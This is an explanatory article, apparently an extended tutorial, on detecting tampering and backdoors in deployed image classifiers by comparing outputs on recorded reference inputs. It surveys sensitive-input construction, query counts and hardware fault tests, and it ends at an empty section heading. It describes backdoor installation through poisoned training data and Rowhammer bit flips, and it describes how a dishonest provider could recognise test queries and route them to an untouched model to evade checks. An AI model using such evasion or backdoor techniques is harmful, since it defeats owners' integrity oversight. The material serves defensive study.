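# Detecting tampering and backdoors in deployed vision models with reference inputs and deviation thresholds

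## What a reference-input check compares

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits, kinds of traffic sign or the names of people who work in a building. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose output for a picture depends on their weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The smallest digit reader tested in *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) has about 200,000 weights, and the largest image network has more than 140 million. The owner of a classifier often runs it in a cloud service or on a customer's device, where the weights can change without the owner's knowledge.

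A reference-input check tests a deployed vision model for tampering and backdoors. Before deployment, the owner records the model's outputs on a small set of images. Later, the owner sends the same images to the deployed copy and raises an alarm if its outputs differ from the recorded ones by more than a set threshold.

### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of height H and width W has H × W × 3 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every point, usually between 0 and 255. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one score per class. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

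$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of class $c$. The label is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a face recogniser can identify three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe. For one photograph, their scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which give probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is Ana. Someone then alters the weights, lowering Ana's score by 0.2 and raising Ben's by 0.1. Ana's probability falls to about 0.60, but the label stays the same. For a second photograph, the original scores were 1.55, 1.50 and 0.1, so Ana was only narrowly ahead, and the same shift changes the label to Ben.

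The second photograph lay close to a decision boundary. Le Merrer and Trédan define an input as being on the boundary when at least two classes tie for the highest probability. The boundaries divide the space of all possible images into regions, each with one label. Changing the weights moves the boundaries, and an image's label changes only if a boundary passes over it. Le Merrer and Trédan illustrate this with a toy network that separates two classes of points. When they subtracted 0.1 from every weight in its first layer, the boundaries shifted slightly and a few points ended up on the wrong side. Most images are far from any boundary, so owners look for sensitive inputs, which are images whose output changes when the model changes slightly.

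How much of this the owner can observe depends on what the service returns. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish three forms of output: a probability for every class, a ranked list of the few most probable labels, and the top label alone. Both photographs above would have revealed the change if the service returned probabilities, but only the second would have if it returned just the top label. Le Merrer and Trédan assume this label-only access throughout, partly because services have a reason to withhold probabilities, which help outsiders copy a model.

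### The four steps

The procedure is short.

1. The owner runs the trusted original, the copy known to be good, on a set of chosen images and stores each image with its output. These images are the reference inputs.
2. The owner deploys the model by uploading it to a provider or installing it on a device.
3. At some later time the owner sends the reference inputs to the deployed model through the ordinary query interface.
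4. The owner compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. The measured difference is the deviation, and a deviation at or above the alarm threshold counts as a changed model.

With labels only, the natural deviation is the share of reference inputs whose label has changed. For a trusted original $M$, a deployed model $M'$ and a set $S$ of reference inputs, Le Merrer and Trédan write it as

$$\Delta(M, M', S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \delta\big(M(x), M'(x)\big)$$

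where $\delta$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Both they and He and colleagues raise the alarm at a single changed label. They argue that an unaltered network always gives the same label to the same image, so that a false alarm cannot happen. This is true of a deterministic model, and the alarm threshold has to make room for any deployment that is not quite deterministic.

Agreement on every reference input is weaker evidence that a model is unchanged than a single disagreement is that it has changed. Two models with different weights can have the same decision boundaries, or boundaries that differ only where no reference input tests them. For example, Le Merrer and Trédan set every weight below 0.003 in a digit classifier to zero. This measurably changed the weights, but accuracy on the 10,000 test images stayed at 0.9849, and they could not find an input whose label had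 changed.

### What can alter a deployed model

Hardware faults can alter a model's computation without anyone tampering with it. Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result and leaves no detectable trace, at about one fault per thousand devices in its data centres. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists radiation, ageing parts and manufacturing defects among the causes, and error-correcting codes miss some of these faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU, the kind of chip on which most networks run. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, and other faults wiped out a value or turned it into infinity or an invalid number.

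An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and changes a stored bit. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They flipped the top exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight, which typically multiplies the weight by 65,536. Across five image classifiers, one such flip cut accuracy by between 56% and 80%, which users would notice. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, instead chose a bit whose flip installed a backdoor. The backdoor worked 99.6% of the time on average, and the flip lowered normal accuracy by 0.06%. The number of altered bits is therefore a poor guide to how noticeable an alteration will be.

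Tampering is any unauthorised change to the deployed model, whether malicious or made to save money. It can include ordinary engineering operations such as compression and fine-tuning. Compression makes a model smaller, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 (quantization) or by setting small weights to zero. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data. Engineers routinely do both before deployment, but doing either afterwards without the owner's consent is tampering. The change may barely affect accuracy. When Le Merrer and Trédan quantized one of their digit readers, its accuracy rose from 0.9849 to 0.9851.

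The crudest form of tampering is replacing the model. He et al. point out that a cloud provider can save computing and storage by secretly running a simpler or compressed model instead of the one the customer uploaded, while the customer keeps paying for the full version.

### Backdoors, and one pair of glasses

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or feature the attacker picked. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, that the model behaves normally on other inputs. A backdoor is targeted if the chosen output is one particular class.

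Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) give the standard example in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They trained a face recogniser on photographs of 1,283 people, from a collection of around 600,000 images. They added 57 photographs of various faces to the training data, each with the same pair of purple sunglasses pasted on and all labelled with the name of one chosen person. The trained model then gave that person's name to around 90% of the faces that wore the sunglasses. With a different pair of glasses, the success rate was 0%. The backdoored models scored between 97.5% and 98.0% on ordinary photographs, and a clean model scored 97.83%, so an accuracy test could not have told them apart.

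The attack also worked with real sunglasses, but less consistently. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing them from several angles. With 40 extra training images, every photograph of two of the friends produced the chosen name, but even 200 were not enough to achieve this for the other three. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports reproducing the digital version of the attack, with 97.8% accuracy on normal inputs and success on every input with the sunglasses.

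An owner who does not know the trigger cannot include it in the reference inputs, so the check can detect a backdoor only if installing it also changed how the model responds to images without the trigger.

The check can do even that only if the backdoor arrived after the owner recorded the outputs. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the backdoor enters during training. If the owner then records the finished model's outputs, the record comes from a backdoored network. The deployed copy matches it, so the check passes as long as nothing else changes. A later repair that removed the backdoor might well set off the alarm. In He and colleagues' version of the same glasses example, the attacker slightly modifies a face recogniser that the customer has already uploaded, and a clean record exists for comparison.

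An attack can combine the two timings. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack, published by Dong and others in 2023, in which the attacker trains a model that appears benign but needs only one flipped bit to acquire a backdoor. The recorded original would already include the preparation, and only the flip would come later. In such a case, the check relies heavily on the original being trustworthy but does not test whether it is.

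### Who changed the model, and who sends the answers

Detection results mean different things depending on what stands behind the change, and three situations need separating.

An accidental fault may not appear when the owner runs the check, even though nobody is trying to hide it. According to Meta, silent corruption depends on the data being processed and on voltage, frequency and temperature, and a device may start to fail only after months of use. A faulty chip could therefore process every reference input correctly and still get a customer's image wrong. Repeating the check helps catch faults that come and go, but it helps less with faults that only certain data values trigger, unless the images also vary.

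An outsider who changed the weights wants to stay unnoticed but has no control over the replies. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker is an ordinary user without special privileges who shares a GPU with the victim, and that the GPU's memory error correction is switched off. Other outsiders might alter the model on its way to the cloud or in storage. In each case, the altered model processes the reference inputs and the owner receives its actual outputs. This is also true of the main detection experiments of He and colleagues and of Le Merrer and Trédan. Even where the supposed attacker is a provider that compresses the model to save money, every answer comes from the compressed model.

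Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, assume a dishonest provider with full access to the deployed weights. Such a provider can try to recognise the test queries and falsify the results, or train the altered model to give the recorded outputs on the reference inputs it has identified. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) describes a provider that keeps the original model, routes suspected test queries to it, and serves everyone else from the modified one. The outputs returned for those queries then match the recorded ones exactly. Wang and colleagues respond by making test images that look like normal traffic and using each only for a limited time. Test images that react to the alteration are enough to detect an outsider's tampering, but a dishonest provider must also be unable to recognise them.

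### Why not compare the files?

If the owner can read the deployed weights, a better test is to compare a cryptographic hash of the deployed file with one computed earlier from the trusted original. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. The comparison catches the zeroed weights that changed no label. It also catches a backdoor with no side effects, provided the backdoor was inserted after the original was hashed. The owner doesn't need to choose any images.

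Le Merrer and Trédan observe that computing a hash requires direct access to the weights, which the owner lacks in two common deployments, where the model is embedded in a device the owner cannot open or runs on a remote machine that offers only a query interface. The owner could ask the provider for the hash, but Wang and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider can send the hash of the untouched file, so the owner has to check the model by querying it.

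Even an owner with access to the weights can miss an attack by hashing the wrong copy. Rowhammer flips bits in working memory, so the file on disk would still match, and only a hash of the weights as loaded would reveal the attack. If a chip miscomputes, both copies may be intact. A reference-input check could still detect the fault because it tests the whole path from image to answer.

### Ownership fingerprints are a different tool

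Researchers use the word "fingerprint" for two things with nearly opposite requirements. Zecheng He and colleagues use it for a set of images and the model's recorded outputs on them, which should no longer match the model's outputs after even the slightest change to the model. An ownership fingerprint, or the related watermark, is used to prove that a suspect model was derived from the owner's. It should survive fine-tuning and compression, since a thief will probably do one or the other to the stolen copy. A set of images that works well for one purpose is therefore badly suited to the other.

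Watermarking a model can also trigger a reference-input check. The watermarking method that Le Merrer and Trédan tested fine-tunes the model, so the check registers it like any other alteration. On one of their digit-recognition models, adding the watermark changed the label of 86% of the reference inputs they had placed near the decision boundary. An owner who wants both can avoid this by adding the watermark before recording the reference outputs.

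## Simple reference images and how many are needed

The simplest reference inputs are images the owner already has, such as a sample from the test set (the labelled images held out of training to measure accuracy). The number of images a check needs depends on how often the altered model labels such an image differently from the original.

### Counting the queries

That frequency is the change rate, p. If an altered digit reader gives a new label to 5 of every 100 test images, its change rate on test images is 0.05. An image drawn at random keeps its label with probability 1 − p, and n images drawn independently all keep their labels with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An owner who raises the alarm at a single changed label therefore catches the altered model with probability

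$$D = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

which is the detection rate. For a detection rate of at least 99%, (1 − p)ⁿ can be no more than 0.01. Take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, the inequality turns round:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 6.64, so the owner needs 7 images. At p = 0.01, it is 458.2, so the owner needs 459. Le Merrer and Trédan derive the same formula but report 6 and 458 images, which give 98.4% and 98.998%, just short of 99%.

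| Change rate p | Images for 95% detection | Images for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When p is small, a 99% chance of detection takes roughly 4.6/p queries, so an image with ten times the change rate needs a tenth as many. Le Merrer and Trédan want few queries because each one costs something and a long test is easier to notice. Most of the research therefore looks for images with a higher change rate.

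The owner can't know p in advance, since it depends on tampering that hasn't happened yet. But the owner can alter copies of the model and count how many labels change.

### Four sources of images, compared on digit readers

Le Merrer and Trédan did this in 2019 with images from four sources:

- Random test images, which served as the baseline.
- Random pixels. Each point of a 28 × 28 picture is black or white by chance, so the picture looks like static.
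- Test images that change label under jitter. The owner adds a small random number to every weight in a copy of the model and keeps the images whose label changes.
- Weak adversarial examples. The owner nudges the pixels of test images in the direction that most increases the model's error, by just enough to change the label of as many images as the check needs. These images end up close to a decision boundary.

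The case for using random pixels as reference images is that tampering may move the model's decision boundaries more near them than near realistic pictures. Le Merrer and Trédan expected this because whoever trains or tampers with a model wants it to stay accurate on realistic pictures, which keeps the boundaries roughly in place near those pictures but not near random ones.

They trained a plain layered network, a convolutional network (the usual design for images), and a recurrent network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then altered each network in four ways: quantizing the weights to 8 bits, zeroing small weights until accuracy fell by about one percentage point, fine-tuning on 300 images, and adding a watermark. For each source, they sent 100 images and repeated the experiment ten times.

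In every case, fewer than 2% of the random test images changed label. Some alterations, such as quantizing the plain or the recurrent network, were still undetected after 100 queries. The adversarial images did best on average, and up to 79% of them changed label on the recurrent network after small weights were zeroed. Random pixels came second. The jitter method did very well on the plain network, where half of its images changed label after fine-tuning and 38.5% after zeroing, but it was the weakest of the three alternatives on the recurrent network. Le Merrer and Trédan suspect that the recurrent network was less sensitive to noise in its weights because it was trained for much longer, about 900 passes over the data compared with 10 for the others.

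The fifth kind of tampering was a backdoor. The experiment used a public demonstration program that trains a convolutional network to read digits and installs a backdoor by one of two methods. It compared only two kinds of reference image, random test images and images made of random pixels. With the first method, the label changed for about 5.2% of the test images and 45.6% of the random-pixel images. The second method gave almost the same figures. By the formula, a 99% chance of detection requires 86 test images or 8 random-pixel images. Ten test images would miss this backdoor 58% of the time.

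The backdoor lowered the network's accuracy only from 93.97% to 93.40%, although labels changed on 5% of images. Many of the changes therefore cancelled out, with some wrong answers becoming right or turning into different wrong answers. Comparing labels image by image detects all of these changes, including those that don't show up in the accuracy score.

The 45.6% figure comes from one backdoor program and one small network that was already rather inaccurate for this task before the tampering. It shows that static can produce a far stronger reaction than ordinary images, but it does not justify using eight images for a different model. Static also looks nothing like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider could easily pick it out.

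For larger networks, there is evidence only on the baseline and the jitter method. Le Merrer and Trédan zeroed small weights in five public image networks, which had between 4 million and 144 million weights, and sent each network 100 images chosen from 10,000 photographs of faces. The networks had not learned to identify the people in the photographs, but the check still works because the labels only have to be repeatable, not correct. The mildest alteration changed no labels for random or jitter-selected photographs. The next level changed labels only for the jitter-selected ones, and at higher levels their labels changed up to 15 times as often as those of random photographs.

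The gap between random and jitter-selected images was wider for mild tampering with the plain digit classifier. As Le Merrer and Trédan raised the cut-off below which they set weights to zero, 0.01% to 0.5% of random test images changed label, compared with 1% to 10% of jitter-selected images. Achieving the same detection rate with random images took about 100 times as many queries.

Both methods failed at the bottom of that range. The cut-off of 0.003 described earlier changed no labels among the 10,000 test images. A cut-off of 0.004 lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, a net loss of two correct classifications, but changed no labels among either method's reference inputs. If exactly two test images change label, an owner who picks images at random has to send about 9,000 of the 10,000 for a 99% chance of including at least one of the two.

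### Image sets for testing hardware in the field

Engineers who build chips for neural networks use the same procedure to look for faults. A chip in a car or a medical device can develop a defect years after it leaves the factory. Unlike conventional self-tests, a few test images sent between the normal ones can check for such defects without interrupting the chip's work. *AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) surveys 13 ways to obtain these images by selecting existing pictures, modifying them or generating new ones. The usual measure of success is fault coverage, the share of simulated faults that at least one test image exposes.

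Reference images can be chosen by testing candidates on simulated faults. In *A Self-Test Framework for Detecting Fault-induced Accuracy Drop in Neural Network Accelerators*, Meng, Hosseini and Yang (2021) made 1,680 faulty copies of two image classifiers by flipping random bits of the weights, flipping only the top bit of some weights, or letting the stored values drift. They ran the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, through these copies and counted how often each image's predicted label changed. The best images had labels that changed often under all three kinds of fault. Meng and colleagues then tested sets of 5 to 20 of these images on faulty copies not used for selection, treating any changed label as a sign of a fault. On the larger classifier, VGG-16, the sets missed between 2% and 5% of the faulty copies. Meng and colleagues judged 15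 images a good compromise between using few images and missing few faults.

Those simulations take a lot of computing, so Meng and Yang, in *Exploring Image Selection for Self-Testing in Neural Network Accelerators*, looked for scores that an owner can calculate without simulating faults. They used each of five scores to pick about 20 CIFAR-10 images and compared them with the images from the 2021 work. The table gives the detection rates when each bit of the weights had a 0.05% or 0.5% chance of flipping.

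| Images chosen for | VGG-16, 0.05% | VGG-16, 0.5% | ResNet-20, 0.05% | ResNet-20, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the top class | 45% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% |
| Small gap between the top two classes | 30% | 92.5% | 60% | 95% |
| Strong effect of weight changes on the error | 22.5% | 72.5% | 15% | 100% |
| Small gap and strong effect combined | 47.5% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Number of neurons activated | 0% | 10% | 0% | 22.5% |
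| Label changes under simulated faults (2021 images) | 0% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

Each figure rests on about 40 faulty copies, so differences of a few points mean little. An owner who wants a simple method can use the one in the first row, which picks the images on which the trusted original is least confident. It takes one run over the test set and did about as well as anything more elaborate. Choosing images that activate as many neurons as possible did badly. Meng and Yang attribute this to the score weighting all neurons equally, which favours images that activate unimportant ones.

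The images in the last row had worked well in 2021, when the earlier team chose them using Keras, a software framework for neural networks. Meng and Yang tested them in PyTorch, which converts weights to 8 bits differently, and the images lost nearly all of their sensitivity to faults in the resulting version of the network. An owner should therefore choose reference inputs on the exact version that will be deployed, after any conversion.

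A fault rate of 0.05% also means about 60,000 flipped bits in this VGG-16, which has about 15 million 8-bit weights. Testing with the best image set still missed more than half of the copies with that fault rate. Most random flips hit bits that have little effect. When Meng and Yang flipped only the top bit of the affected weights, testing with the least-confident images detected every faulty copy. These results don't show that 20 images would be enough to detect the single, carefully chosen flip that installed a backdoor in the Rowhammer attack described earlier.

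Faults in a chip's arithmetic are easier to expose, because a broken multiplier can spoil many of the calculations for every image. In *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) looked for stuck-at faults, in which a point in the circuit permanently holds a 0 or a 1. They used chip-testing software to find, for each fault, an input value that would expose it when multiplied by one of the network's own weights, then placed these values at the pixels that the GPU would send to the right multiplier. Six such images exposed 94.7% of the multiplier faults for one network, and eight exposed 95.5% for another. The same number of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs or random images exposed about 85%, and checkerboards about 81%.

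They compared the outputs of the network's first layer, which an owner with only a query interface cannot see. Later layers can absorb a small error before it reaches the label. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, therefore looked at the final label, using a digit reader with 8-bit weights on a small processor. They combined the chip-testing values with an image for which the network scores all ten digits almost equally. The combined image changed the label for 96.01% of the multiplier faults, compared with 94.93% for an ordinary MNIST digit and 93.84% for random noise. In their sample of 551 faults, it exposed six more than the ordinary digit.

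Porsia and colleagues attribute the high scores to the number of multiplications. The first layer alone performs 117,600, and only 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers are possible, so almost any varied picture exercises most of the multiplier. Their lowest-scoring image, at 90.4%, repeated the same few test values.

One image can detect more if the device returns probabilities. In *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, Ahmed and Tahoori (2023) report 100% fault coverage from one constructed image on networks with up to 201 layers. Their simulated hardware stores weights in memristors, components that hold a value as an electrical resistance. The method compares the whole distribution of outputs, so it cannot work if the device returns only labels.

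Some faults are hard to expose with any small set of images. According to the *AI Eye Charts* survey, Chaudhuri and colleagues generated 10 or 11 images that exposed 90% of the faults in the sign and exponent bits of 32-bit numbers, but only 30% of those in the mantissa, which holds the fine digits. Mantissa faults are harder to detect because they change a result only slightly, which is also why they often do no harm.

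### When several images count as one

The formula for the detection rate is exact for a given altered model if the owner draws each image independently and at random. Real sets often don't meet this condition. Ten frames from one video of a stop sign are so similar that if a decision boundary moves past one, it will probably move past all ten. Suppose a set of 100 images consists of ten groups of ten near-copies, and the change rate is 5%. The formula gives a detection rate of 99.4%. If the model's outputs for the images in each group always change together, the set is only as effective as ten independent images, and the true rate is 40%.

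Images that look quite different can also test mostly the same weights. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (2019) measured the share of a network's weights that can affect the output for at least one image in a set. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, 10 well-chosen training images covered about 78% of the weights, 20 covered up to 82%, and going from 20 to 10,000 added only 4%. Adding more ordinary images will not help detect tampering with weights that such images do not reach. Images built by following the network's gradients (its response to small changes) raised coverage to almost 100%.

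Random noise did worst on this measure, with the average noise image reaching only 12% or 13% of the weights. Random pixels did well on the digit reader with a backdoor, but the two experiments measured different things. A noise image may depend on few weights and still change label easily when those weights move. Noise is therefore a good choice for detecting tampering that alters weights throughout the network, but a poor one for detecting a change to a few weights that it doesn't use. A set that mixes noise with varied ordinary images is less likely to miss either kind of tampering.

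The formula can also overestimate the chance of detection when some alterations change more test images than others. Suppose half of all alterations change 10% of test images and the other half change none. The average change rate is 5%, for which the formula again gives a 99.4% chance of detection with 100 images, but the owner will catch only about half of the alterations, however many images the set contains.

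The hardware results show how large the error can be. On VGG-16, Meng and colleagues' miss rate fell from 5% to 2% as the set grew from 5 images to 20. If the 20 images had behaved like four independent sets of five, the miss rate would have fallen to 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. The images added later ranked lower, which may explain a little of the gap, but more probably a few faulty copies differed too little from the original for any of the images to expose them. It is safer to measure the complete set's detection rate on many altered copies and use the formula only for a first estimate of how many images are needed.

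### What a clean result proves

Suppose that the owner sends 100 randomly drawn test images and no label changes. The change rate might be zero, but it might also be small enough for 100 images to miss. With a change rate of p, a clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest change rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

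$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is 2.95% for 100 images, about 1% for 300, and about 0.3% for 1,000. The 95% confidence level means that if the true change rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no changes. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that nobody has tampered with the model.

The bound also applies only to the kind of image the owner sampled. A clean result on 100 ordinary photographs means that at most about 3% of ordinary photographs are likely to get a new label. Every photograph containing a backdoor's trigger could still get a new label, and the weights could still have been changed. For the digit reader with the 0.003 cut-off, the clean result on 10,000 images indicates only that the change rate on similar digits is below about 0.03%.

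Hardware tests have a similar limit. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a self-test that runs four fixed test inputs through a grid of multipliers, using whichever weights the chip has just loaded. Those weights cannot expose every circuit fault, so coverage stays below 100%. Passing the test still indicates, with very high certainty, that the chip will compute correctly with that block of weights, but each new block needs its own test.

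The bound holds only if the images are drawn at random. If a dishonest provider knows the images and keeps their labels the same, a clean result is no evidence about other pictures. Images chosen for their sensitivity don't give the bound either, because they don't represent the pictures that users send. A clean result on them can still be better evidence that the model is intact, provided that the owner has measured how often the set detects altered copies of the model and that the real tampering resembles the simulated kind. An owner who wants both sensitive detection and a bound for ordinary use can keep two sets, one chosen for sensitivity and a random sample of about 300 images for the 1% bound.

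## Building images that react to small changes in the model

Selecting images from a test set finds only the sensitive inputs already in it. An owner who has the trusted original model can also build sensitive inputs, by adjusting the pixels of an ordinary photograph until the model's output depends strongly on the exact values of its weights. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) introduced this approach, and later researchers mostly compare their methods with the 2019 version, Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting. Most newer methods move the image towards a decision boundary, but they differ in which part of it they aim for and how much access to the model they need.

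### The idea on a single unit

The smallest possible classifier is a logistic unit, which decides between two classes. It multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and turns the sum $z$ into the probability $p$ of the first class:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The derivative gives the effect of a slight change in one weight:

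$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial w_i} = p(1-p)\,x_i$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same small change in the weights moves the probability about 25 times as far for an image on the boundary as for one that the unit classifies with 99% confidence. If tampering lowers z by 0.1 for both images, the boundary image's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.475 and its label changes. The other image's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.989, and its label would change only if z fell by 4.6.

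The other factor is the pixel's value. If a pixel is black (0), its weight has no effect on the output, so the image cannot reveal tampering with that weight. A good image makes the model's prediction uncertain and gives as many weights as possible a nonzero input.

### Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting

He and colleagues extend this to a full network. Let $W$ be the weights that the owner wants to protect and $\Delta w$ the unknown change that an attacker makes to them. For small changes, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the effect on the model's output for class $i$:

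$$f_i(W+\Delta w, x) - f_i(W,x) \approx \nabla_W f_i(W,x)\cdot \Delta w$$

The gradient $\nabla_W f_i$ lists how strongly that output responds to each weight. The best image would make the change as large as possible, but the owner doesn't know $\Delta w$. He and colleagues therefore maximise the squared length of the gradients, summed over all the outputs:

$$S(x) = \sum_i \lVert \nabla_W f_i(W,x)\rVert^2$$

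They treat the squared change in the output as proportional to this sum. The change also depends on the direction of the tampering, and tampering at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect. The proportionality holds on average if the tampering shifts every weight independently by a random amount with mean zero and the same variance σ², which makes the expected squared change σ²S(x). Rounding the weights to 8 bits comes fairly close to this assumption. Setting the smallest weights to zero is further from it, because that leaves the large weights unchanged.

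The owner builds each image as follows.

1. Start from a natural image.
2. Calculate S for that image, using the trusted original.
3. Calculate how S depends on each pixel, and move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it.
4. Reset any pixel that has left the allowed range, such as 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat until the image differs from the natural one by more than a set amount, or for at most 1,000 steps.

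Steps 3 and 4 together are called projected gradient ascent. The limit in step 5 keeps the image looking natural. When He and colleagues removed the limit for a face recogniser, sensitivity rose steeply and then levelled off, but visible artefacts built up in the images.

They included only the last layer's weights in W because, they said, every known attack changed that layer and the output responds to it most. But a Rowhammer attack can flip a bit in any layer. Changing an earlier weight still alters the signals that reach the last layer, so the model's outputs for these images may well change, but the objective doesn't ensure that they will.

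For a last-layer weight $w_{jk}$, which connects neuron $k$ to class $j$, the gradient has the same two factors as in the logistic unit:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial w_{jk}} = p_i(\delta_{ij}-p_j)\,h_k$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same class and 0 otherwise, and $h_k$ is the neuron's output. Many neurons output zero for any given image, so that image cannot reveal changes to the weights leading out of them. He and colleagues therefore generate a pool of 500 sensitive inputs and choose a few that together activate many neurons. They start with the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. On a compressed CIFAR-10 classifier, 8 images chosen this way missed the change no more than 1% of the time, while random selection from the pool needed 20 to do as well. Choosing images by the number of neurons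 they activate did badly in Meng and Yang's hardware tests, but the candidates there were ordinary photographs rather than images already generated to be sensitive.

### Why an image on a boundary is only half as good as it sounds

With label-only access, a large change in the probabilities is useless unless it changes the top class. Let $m$ be the gap between the scores of the top two classes, and $g$ the gradient of that gap with respect to the weights. Tampering changes the gap by about $g \cdot \Delta w$, and the label changes if that wipes the gap out. If the weight changes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability of a new label is

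$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap as large as the typical shift, σ‖g‖, gives a change rate of 16%. A gap a tenth of that size gives 46%, and no gap at all gives 50%. The rate cannot go higher as long as only two classes are in play, because the boundary is as likely to move away from the image as across it.

Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) show this limit in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*. They tested an earlier method that pushes images towards a tie between classes, using a network trained on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They then fine-tuned the network with learning rates (the size of each training step) from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³. At every rate, 47% to 48% of the images changed label. In 72% to 76% of randomly formed pairs, at least one image changed label, which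 is close to the 75% chance of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. The method did worse on CIFAR-10, where for most learning rates about 31% of images changed label.

The owner can get past the limit by sending several images, placing images on both sides of a boundary, or placing each image where more than two classes meet.

### PublicCheck: searching among realistic variations

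The 2019 method uses gradients, so it needs the weights of the trusted original, whereas PublicCheck, by Wang and colleagues, needs only the original's outputs. PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses an image into a list of numbers called the latent code, and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from that code. Small changes to the code alter features such as texture or colour temperature, rather than adding noise to individual pixels.

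1. The owner, or a trusted third party, trains the autoencoder on images similar to the model's training data. Wang and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for this.
2. The encoder turns a training image into its latent code z.
3. A search finds the smallest change Δz for which the rebuilt image gets a new label. The search tries random changes, queries the original with the resulting images and shifts towards the changes that narrowed the lead of the top class. This generally takes fewer than 100 rounds.
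4. The owner adds random noise around that smallest change and rebuilds a batch of images, some just inside the boundary and some just outside.
5. A filter discards images that look too unlike reference pictures of the same class, by a measure of perceptual similarity. About a quarter pass.
6. The owner picks one of the remaining images at random and records the original's label for it.

The amount of noise in step 4 sets the distance from the boundary. With a noise scale of 0.01, one image detected the altered model 65% of the time. The detection rate fell to 59% at the default of 0.05 and to 30% at 0.5. The method needs little data. In these tests, seven images built from a single class were enough for 100% detection, compared with five images built from five classes. Training the autoencoder on 5% of the data instead of 20% lowered detection by less than two percentage points, although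 the rebuilt pictures were less accurate.

In a second version, the owner trains a substitute for the model, makes an altered copy of the substitute, and searches for the smallest latent change that makes the two disagree. This version uses information about the likely direction of the tampering, which the first version lacks. On compressed models, it raised the detection rate of a single image by 15% to 20%.

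### IBSF: where several classes meet

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, place each image where K classes are almost equally probable. Their method, IBSF, starts from a natural image and by default takes the K classes to which the original gives the highest probabilities. It then adjusts the pixels to maximise the partial entropy of those classes:

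$$H_{\text{partial}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} p_i \log p_i$$

After each step, the method clips the change so that the image stays close to the natural one. For K of 3 or more, the maximum gives every chosen class a probability of 1/K and all the others zero, as intended. Each term is largest when p is 1/e, or about 0.37, so for K = 2 the maximum gives the two chosen classes 0.37 each and leaves 0.26 for the remaining classes. The two chosen classes still share the highest probability, so the image lies on their boundary.

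Choosing a subset of classes also avoids having to equalise all the class scores, which was harder for networks with more classes. When Gao and colleagues tried it with a fixed limit of 1,000 small steps, the remaining spread, measured by the coefficient of variation, was 0.07 for a network with 10 classes, 4.46 for one with 43 and 41.95 for one with 102. A subset also gives more choice of which tie to place an image at, since ten classes can form 45 different pairs but only one ten-way tie.

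### What the IBSF proof establishes

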